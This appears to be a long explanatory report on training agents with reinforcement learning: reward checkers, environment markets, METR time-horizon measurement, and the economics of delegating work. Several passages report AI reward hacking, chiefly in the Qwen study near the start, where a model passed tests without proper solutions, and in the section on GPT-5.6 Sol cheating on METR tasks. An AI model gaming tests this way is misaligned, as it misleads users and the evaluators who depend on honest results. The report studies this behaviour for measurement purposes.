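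For web pages, the team used a model to score each attempt against a rubric of about 26 items per task. Its ranking of eight models, based on average scores over 671 tasks, was close to the human judges' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91, depending on the judge model). But in individual head-to-head comparisons, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Training rewards individual attempts, so a judge that ranks models well can still be a poor source of reward.

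Models trained against judges that were given only code and screenshots also learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that opens the page in a browser, clicks through it and scores a recording worked better. Training on the best of four attempts, as chosen by this judge, raised a human-judged score from 78 to 84.

For everyday programming help, the team used users' replies to judge the assistant's work. It collected 125,528 recorded sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant, and a model labelled each of the engineers' replies as approval, disapproval or neither. Leaving out the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, because satisfied users usually move on to the next request. One method trained a model to be more likely to produce approved work and less likely to produce rejected work. That model fixed 59.8%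 of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all of the work equally. A model trained without the rejected work did worse than the one that imitated everything, which suggests that even failed attempts contain a lot of useful programming.

The remaining task was to build a whole program from a written description. Another agent checked the work by drawing up a checklist, examining the program and giving it a score. The team tested this evaluator on 104 projects that already had thorough tests. Its mistakes included reading the code without running it, repairing bugs before scoring the work, and excusing failures. As the team improved the instructions, the evaluator's success at picking the best of up to four versions rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%. Training on about 9,100 examples that the evaluator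 had approved gave a final score of 23.5, against 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Training for longer on all 19,050 examples gave 24.8, so in this case more data made up for the lack of a checker.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. Either the model learns to exploit the checker, or its attempts all score so similarly that it has little left to learn from. The team's remedy is to keep rebuilding the checker during training, for example by adding newly discovered shortcuts to the monitor's list.

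The evidence for this is strongest for tests. Late in the run without a monitor, the model kept passing the tests while its share of proper solutions fell sharply. The team used the user feedback and the evaluating agent only to label or select training examples, so it didn't find out whether those checkers would become unreliable under long reinforcement learning. The conclusion also may not hold outside ordinary programming. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs shouldn't become unreliable in the same way, although someone still has to make sure it is checking the right theorem.

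### How developers build and buy environments

Pretraining could use text that already existed on the internet, but someone has to build most tasks for reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the industry that has grown up to build them. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the article in January 2026, and many of the figures are the firm's own estimates.

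Coding environments are in the greatest demand. The SWE-rebench pipeline started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public projects. For each one, a language model worked out how to install the project, and the pipeline ran the project's tests before and after the change. It kept a change as a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, all of the failing tests passed afterwards and no other test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. Developers can create more tasks by having a language model plant bugs in working code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

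To train agents for office work, developers need copies of the software that people use. A copy of one website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies that it has spent several million dollars. More than 35 companies sell environments, and almost all are start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen of them, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall.

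Expert labour appears to cost far more than copies of software. Developers hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through firms such as Surge and Mercor to design tasks, write solutions and specify rewards, on contracts that typically last at least three months. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion. Scale AI, which led the market before Meta absorbed most of the company, took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024. These firms also supply other training data, so not all of that revenue came from reinforcement learning.

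Agents may reduce the work needed to build environments. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes a coding agent that built an environment for counting objects in images and used it to train a small model, whose score on the task rose from 25.0% to 96.9%. This saved engineering work, but a program can check a count, so the example does not show how to check a contract or a business plan.

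### Whether the skill carries over

Nobody can build a training environment for every job. According to Dwarkesh Patel, AI labs are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will teach general skills, such as working on an open-ended problem for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. An agent could then apply those skills to tasks that have no checker.

Progress on office work is weak evidence that training transfers to tasks it didn't include. Experts judged GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human professional's on about 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test, which come from 44 occupations. But developers now buy training tasks for the same kinds of work, and Kourabi and Patel attribute advertised gains in making spreadsheets and slides directly to additional reinforcement learning. Researchers can't measure transfer without knowing which tasks the training left out.

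Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley knew what their models had been trained on because they did the training themselves. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but did not produce gains everywhere else.

They explain this as a shift in the strategies a model prefers, and the shift can help or harm depending on what a new task requires. In a simplified version of their theory, training eliminates the strategies it doesn't favour and divides their probability among the rest in the original proportions. Suppose that on a new task, a model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and carries out each one perfectly. Training on mathematics favours A and B, so C disappears and B's share rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%. The success rate therefore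 rises from 30% to 37.5% if only B works on the new task, but falls from 20% to zero if only C works.

These were small models that trained on one or two subjects. Training on thousands of varied environments should leave fewer useful strategies without support, but few public measurements test whether it does. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a commentary, argues that much work on making reinforcement learning generalize beyond checkable tasks has not yet produced large gains, and that models still have worse judgement than an intern in many areas of software engineering. Dwarkesh Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse when they handle longer texts than they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones, but concedes he may be reading too much into it.

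### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@1,024 is almost 100%. On a single problem, raising p raises pass@k for every k. Across several problems, average pass@k can fall for large k even though average p rises. This happens, for example, if training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 1% to zero.

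| Attempts allowed | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in 2025, which suggested that training narrows what a model can do. Liu and colleagues reported the same year that prolonged training broadened it. Both effects appeared in the Berkeley experiments. The large gains generally came where the original model had solved few problems even with many attempts.

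Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 answers from before training and 16 from after, for each of 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16. Training may not have created these strategies, because a strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time.

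When answers are easy to guess, pass@k with a large k can also make a model seem to have abilities it doesn't have. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Whether training adds a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable often matters less to users than it does in theory. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is useful only if something can pick out the success. A program can do that for a bug fix, but nobody will read a thousand draft contracts to find the good one. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the user has gained an ability for practical purposes, even if the model could already produce a good contract by luck. For work that can't be checked easily, the relevant measure is therefore pass@1, the success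 rate on a single attempt.

### Learning from the world without resets

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want agents to rely much less on tasks and judgements that people prepare. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they propose that agents learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, in a continuous stream of experience that could last for years. Agents would act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and would learn to plan by predicting how their actions will affect the world, instead of only imitating human reasoning.

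Their rewards would come from measured results. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only predict how the cake will turn out, while someone who eats it can report the result. Users would still choose the goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, then adjust the combination if the user is unhappy with the results. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that nothing in such a reward would make an agent care about people.)

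This would greatly widen the range of work that can be given a reward, but the results wouldn't arrive any faster. The retailer would still wait months to learn whether its pipeline worked. An agent would need to learn much more from each result than current training methods allow, and to retain what it learned.

Most agents begin each task without anything they learned in the last one, even if they reasoned well during it. *SEA-Eval* (2026) calls this problem "episodic amnesia". The usual workaround is to save notes in text files and insert them into later prompts.

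Another approach is to keep the agent's session going from one task to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave five agents series of related research tasks, most with a 30-minute limit, and compared continued sessions with fresh ones for each task. Agents in continued sessions were ahead by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit but by 1.2 at the deadline, so experience mostly helped them reach a good answer sooner.

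A long session can also preserve mistakes. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, agents took fewer steps per request as a session went on, which may have made early errors harder to catch. Resetting the environment partway through helped on tasks where an agent had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where it had been doing well. Some of that pattern may be chance, because the researchers grouped tasks by the same scores they used as the baseline, and an unlucky run tends to be followed by a better one.

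*No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026) addresses this problem by turning GAIA2, a test of digital assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, into sequences in which conversation history, files and earlier mistakes carry forward. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that agents with good scores on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences. Froger and colleagues then trained agents on whole sequences so that they could learn how early actions limit later ones. This made the agents more reliable, even on kinds of task that weren't in the training. If this result holds up, it is evidence that a way of working can transfer even when knowledge of a subject doesn't. But Voss gives no figures for the size of either effect, and *No Reset* was still under review when he wrote.

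*CRONOS* (2026) tested a similar method on robots that had to perform four tasks in a row. Models trained with and without resets did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time when trained without resets and 26% of the time when trained with them, and the gap widened on later tasks.

These agents learn to cope with long sessions, but their parameters stop changing once training ends. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) comes closer to learning on the job. Its method stores lessons from an agent's mistakes as adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that attach to a model. Adapters from three tasks raised the success rate on a series of 165 tasks from 36.4% to 52.7%. Lessons from easy tasks also helped with harder ones, raising success from 40.7% to 51.2%. Learning that never stops is a much bigger step. *Continual Reinforcement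 Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) surveys tests of it and finds that results on some of the most realistic tests mainly show how difficult the problem remains.

Records of past work may partly make up for the lack of repeated attempts. Business Standard's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes Dream-RSI, a Google system that turns the record of an earlier search for solutions into a simulator. Researchers can use it to test new search strategies without running the original agent again. Google says this reduced calls to the agent by up to 162 times compared with one existing system. But a record contains only the results of actions that someone took. The retailer could use last year's sales to see what revenue table a different pipeline would have produced, but not how customers would have responded if the shops had ordered different stock.

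## How long and how reliably an agent can work alone

An agent trained on any of these rewards could improve by finishing longer tasks, failing less often at tasks of a given length, or handling more kinds of work. People who call an agent "highly capable" may mean any of these, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another. For example, an agent that completes half of all day-long programming tasks is too unreliable to run a payroll unattended, and it may be useless for negotiating a lease.

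Better training would probably first make agents more reliable on tasks that a program can check, because reinforcement learning builds on successes the model already has. Longer tasks should follow, because a long task is a chain of steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. If training halves the error rate to 0.5% per step, that rises to 61%, and the length of task it completes half the time doubles, from 69 steps to 138. Real agents notice some of their mistakes, so training them to recover would also let them finish longer tasks, even if each step were no more accurate. The range of work agents can do would probably grow last, because someone has to build tasks and checkers for each new kind of work unless skills carry over from other kinds.

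### How METR measures length

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can complete is its time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), introduced. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for the task. It doesn't measure how long the agent can run, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

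METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results:

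p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, T50 is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve falls to 80%.

The 50% horizon has grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

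METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew a little over threefold per year. Using a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth per year, before it corrected an error that affected its measurements. More recent accounts usually give a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth per year.

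The trend is more certain than any single point on it. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR can find a model's limit only with tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

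*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The check couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent growth would be faster than the chart shows.

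Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't make it harder for AI by the same amount at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon can rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without the model having improved much.

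METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

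### From half the time to nearly always

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that Mythos had nearly reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure only at the 50% standard. There was plenty of room left at 80%, and more at 95%.

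A simple model connects the two standards. Toby Ord, who made the case that reinforcement learning is inefficient, has also suggested that agents may have a constant failure rate, like the decay of a radioactive atom. In every minute of a task (measured in human time), the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake, however far it has got. If it has a 50% chance of surviving a task of length T50, it has a 25% chance of surviving two such lengths in a row and 12.5% for three. In general:

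p(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the horizon at any other success rate p as t = T50 × log(p) ÷ log(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 times the 50% horizon.

This model can be tested on Claude Opus 4.5, the example used in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR. The interview gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes. The exact figure on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes.

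| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Prediction for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 4 minutes |

METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, less than a third of what a constant failure rate predicts. The prediction was closer for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, compared with a predicted 44 minutes.

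Success falls more gradually with task length than it would if the failure rate were constant. At a constant rate matching its 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 should have solved 94% of 27-minute tasks, but it solved about 80%. On tasks twice as long as that horizon, a constant rate gives 25% success, while the type of curve METR uses, drawn through the measured 80% and 50% points, gives 40%. The agent is therefore worse at short tasks than its 50% horizon suggests, and probably better at very long ones.

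The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of work, with a 50% horizon of 1 hour on one and 16 hours on the other. On an even mix of the two, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours. If a single failure rate applied to all the work, that would imply an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The actual figure is 40 minutes, because the agent often fails even short tasks of the harder kind. A wider spread in difficulty would make the gap between these two figures bigger.

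METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With only six attempts per task, an agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all six attempts 26% of the time. Still, chance alone is unlikely to produce so many tasks at both extremes.

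GRPO can learn only from the tasks with mixed results. If training made GPT-5 succeed every time on all of them, its success rate at that length would rise to about 67%. To reach 80%, it would also have to solve tasks that it had never solved in six attempts. It fails those because of something it can't do rather than carelessness, and more training on the same tasks may not help.

Another possible explanation is that agents go wrong mainly at the start, for example by misreading the instructions, so the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Measurement error may also account for some of the gap. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes is in the range where Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty, so a small change in the success rate could change the horizon a lot.

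A 99% horizon can't be reliably calculated from a 50% one. For Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate gives 4 minutes, while extending METR's type of curve gives about 7 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in fifty has a faulty test, even a perfect agent scores 98%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This extrapolation may be right, but a firm that needs 99% reliability will have to measure the horizon on its own work.

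### When the agent cheats on the test

All of these numbers are valid only if the runs counted as successes were real successes. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and gets a passing score by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the agent's 50% horizon under the first rule, exactly on it under the second and well within it under the third. When the cheating occurs mostly on the longest tasks, where few other results constrain the fitted curve, the choice of rule can change the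 horizon enormously.

The highest figure for Sol is at least 24 times the lowest. If the figure doubles every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider its tasks reliable for measuring above 16 hours, and the two higher figures are far above that, so neither is very reliable.

The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is the most useful to a customer, who gets nothing from a faked result. But it may be too low for someone worried about what a model could do if it tried, since an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. A claim that a new model has doubled the horizon therefore means little without the scoring rule, and comparisons between models are only fair if the same rule applies to both.

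### How much of this holds at work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score them. A two-hour task would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the project might need far less time. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests.

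In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin treats the same facts as reasons to dismiss the chart. He lists differences from real work that METR had acknowledged: the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require economical use of a scarce resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. These are good reasons not to read the horizon as a forecast for office work, but weaker reasons to doubt that agents have improved, because the tasks were just as artificial for the older models.

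Companies that build agents have begun to publish results from using them in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents at the company completed research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on the shorter ones, so at success rates in this low range, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. The figures also confirm that success falls more gradually with length than it would at a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% would have fallen to 21% instead of 35%.

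The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. OpenAI estimated these rates for its own products, and its researchers presumably chose which jobs to give the agents, so a different mix of jobs would give different averages.

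In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the same kind of data to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He finds that the 80% horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

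Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam says an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, so the same work would count as a much shorter task inside OpenAI. The prediction also widens the gap from 15-fold to 33-fold by extrapolating to newer models. The 15-fold figure compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with the 80% horizon of 4 hours that Naam gives for Mythos, the last model on METR's chart before the November update.

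Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This finding is harder to explain by differences in how people time tasks, which would change the horizon's level but not its growth rate. Agents' ability to finish long jobs occasionally may be improving faster than their ability to finish short ones reliably, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to show this.

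METR has also tried measuring agents by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a person working on the same problem achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more. The first test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people need about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise.

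This was a hard test because volunteers had already found the easy improvements. Unlike a time horizon, it shows whether an agent keeps making progress when it has a larger budget. In its September pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a budget version of the speedrun as one of five difficult tasks, alongside a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Agents do worst where the work calls for judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished machine learning work. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 completed long stretches of work, including all of the engineering, by themselves,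 but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had their own answers in mind, which could have made them harder to please.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ran a broader test, giving six models real tasks from the organisation's own office work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, and work that falls short of an employee's standard may still save time if somebody can correct it quickly.

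## What more capable agents would change in the economy

The argument that better agents would bring large economic change has four premises. Agents must be able to do much of the work people are now paid to do. Giving that work to an agent must cost less in total than giving it to a person. Firms must reorganise to use what the agents produce. And other steps, such as review or finding customers, must not hold back the gains.

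If one premise is weak, it limits the effect of the other three, but the four premises aren't independent. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a cycle in which more capable AI drives adoption, adoption justifies spending on infrastructure, and the infrastructure lowers costs and speeds up development.

The evidence for the first premise is strongest in programming, where agents now finish some tasks that take a skilled person many hours. It is weaker for ordinary office work, as Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own tasks showed. Records of how people use AI can't settle the matter. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymized transcripts from November 2025 to measure how complex people's tasks were, how much autonomy they gave Claude and how often it succeeded. But if a user discovered a mistake a week later, the transcript wouldn't show it.

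### What it costs to delegate a task

Suppose a firm can pay a person $400 for a job or give it to an agent. Each run of the agent costs $10 (c), and an employee spends $60 worth of time checking the result (k). The agent does the job properly 60% of the time (p). The check accepts all good work but also lets through 10% of the failures (m), and each of these later costs the firm $2,000 (L). When the check rejects an attempt, the agent starts again. The expected cost of the job is then:

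cost = ((c + k) + L(1 − p)m) / (p + (1 − p)m)

The numerator is the average cost of one attempt. Running and checking an attempt costs $70, and the 4% chance (0.4 × 0.1) of a failure that the check misses adds $80. The denominator is the chance that an attempt passes the check, which is 64%, so the job takes about 1.6 attempts on average. Dividing $150 by 0.64 gives about $234, which is $166 less than the person costs.

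| Change to the example | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | $234 |
| Running the agent is free | $219 |
| The agent succeeds 90% of the time | $99 |
| The check misses half of the failures | $588 |
| The agent succeeds 70% of the time, but the check misses half of the failures | $435 |

Making the agent free saves only about $16, because most of the cost comes from the employee's time and the failures that the check misses. Work that only looks finished affects the cost much more than the agent's price does. If the check misses more than about 27% of failures, delegating the task costs more than having a person do it.

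The firm may not notice. When the check misses half of the failures, the share of attempts that pass rises from 64% to 80%, so the agent appears to have improved. But a quarter of the accepted work is now bad, up from one-sixteenth. The agent in the last row of the table does good work more often than the original one, but its failures are more convincing, and it costs almost twice as much to use. Reward hacking during training can produce failures of this kind.

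The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Real agents fail some tasks on every attempt, so a firm might give up after one rejected attempt and pay the person. The expected cost is then $294 if the check misses 10% of failures and $550 if it misses half. The comparison also assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If one in twenty of the person's jobs contained a $2,000 mistake, using the person would cost an average of $500 per job. A firm may also delegate to an agent even when the total cost is higher, if a customer bears the loss from the agent's mistakes.

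Very high reliability would change costs more abruptly, because the firm could stop checking the agent's work. At 60% success, leaving out the check would bring the cost to $810 per job. But above about 96.5% success, the check costs more than the losses it prevents. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time would cost about $30 per job unchecked, less than a tenth of what the person costs. However, the firm would need to do a lot of checking to know that the agent was that reliable.

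### Cheaper models and more expensive agents

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines archived price lists with records of how much text models read and wrote during tests. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the lowest price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Among open models, which face more competition because anyone can run them, the price fell about threefold each year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The paper attributes this remaining drop to better algorithms.

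Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall. Its index of list prices per token, adjusted for each model's capability, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for about the same price as older ones, while individual models barely got cheaper. The index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

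Gundlach and colleagues follow a buyer who always moves to the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu follows prices across the market. Even if tokens get cheaper, a finished task may not, because an agent may use more tokens. Zhu's data can't show whether the price per task rose or fell, since the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Zhu cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but the data behind the index include too few of the cheapest models to test that estimate.

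In the example above, a run can cost up to about $116 before the agent loses its advantage over the person. Costs will probably fall further below that limit for a firm that gives agents the same routine job every year, but may not for one that always wants the best agent and gives it longer jobs. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI at the company rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. That would pay for four hours of human research work at the $150 an hour METR assumed. Running costs are already limiting AI use at several of the companies in McKinsey's latest survey, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*.

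### More code, but fewer extra products

Software firms have used agents the longest and record almost everything their programmers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), within a year. The company put no limit on AI spending.

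Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate is an increase of 46%, most of which came gradually as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who haven't yet adopted AI, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

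Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19. That is still little compared with an engineer's pay, but it doesn't include the cost of checking the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the work and covered 84% of pull requests by the end of the period.

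In terms of the delegation formula, the company spent less on each check, at the risk of missing more failures. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they don't capture outages, undiscovered bugs or code that will be hard to maintain.

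*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, so part of it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI code.

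More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raced coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But projects increased by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. The paper also found moderately more new apps across four large app stores, but no increase in total use.

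They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At that value, if the price of AI fell tenfold relative to human effort, a firm would use only about 1.8 times as much AI for each hour of human work. At an elasticity of 1, it would use ten times as much.

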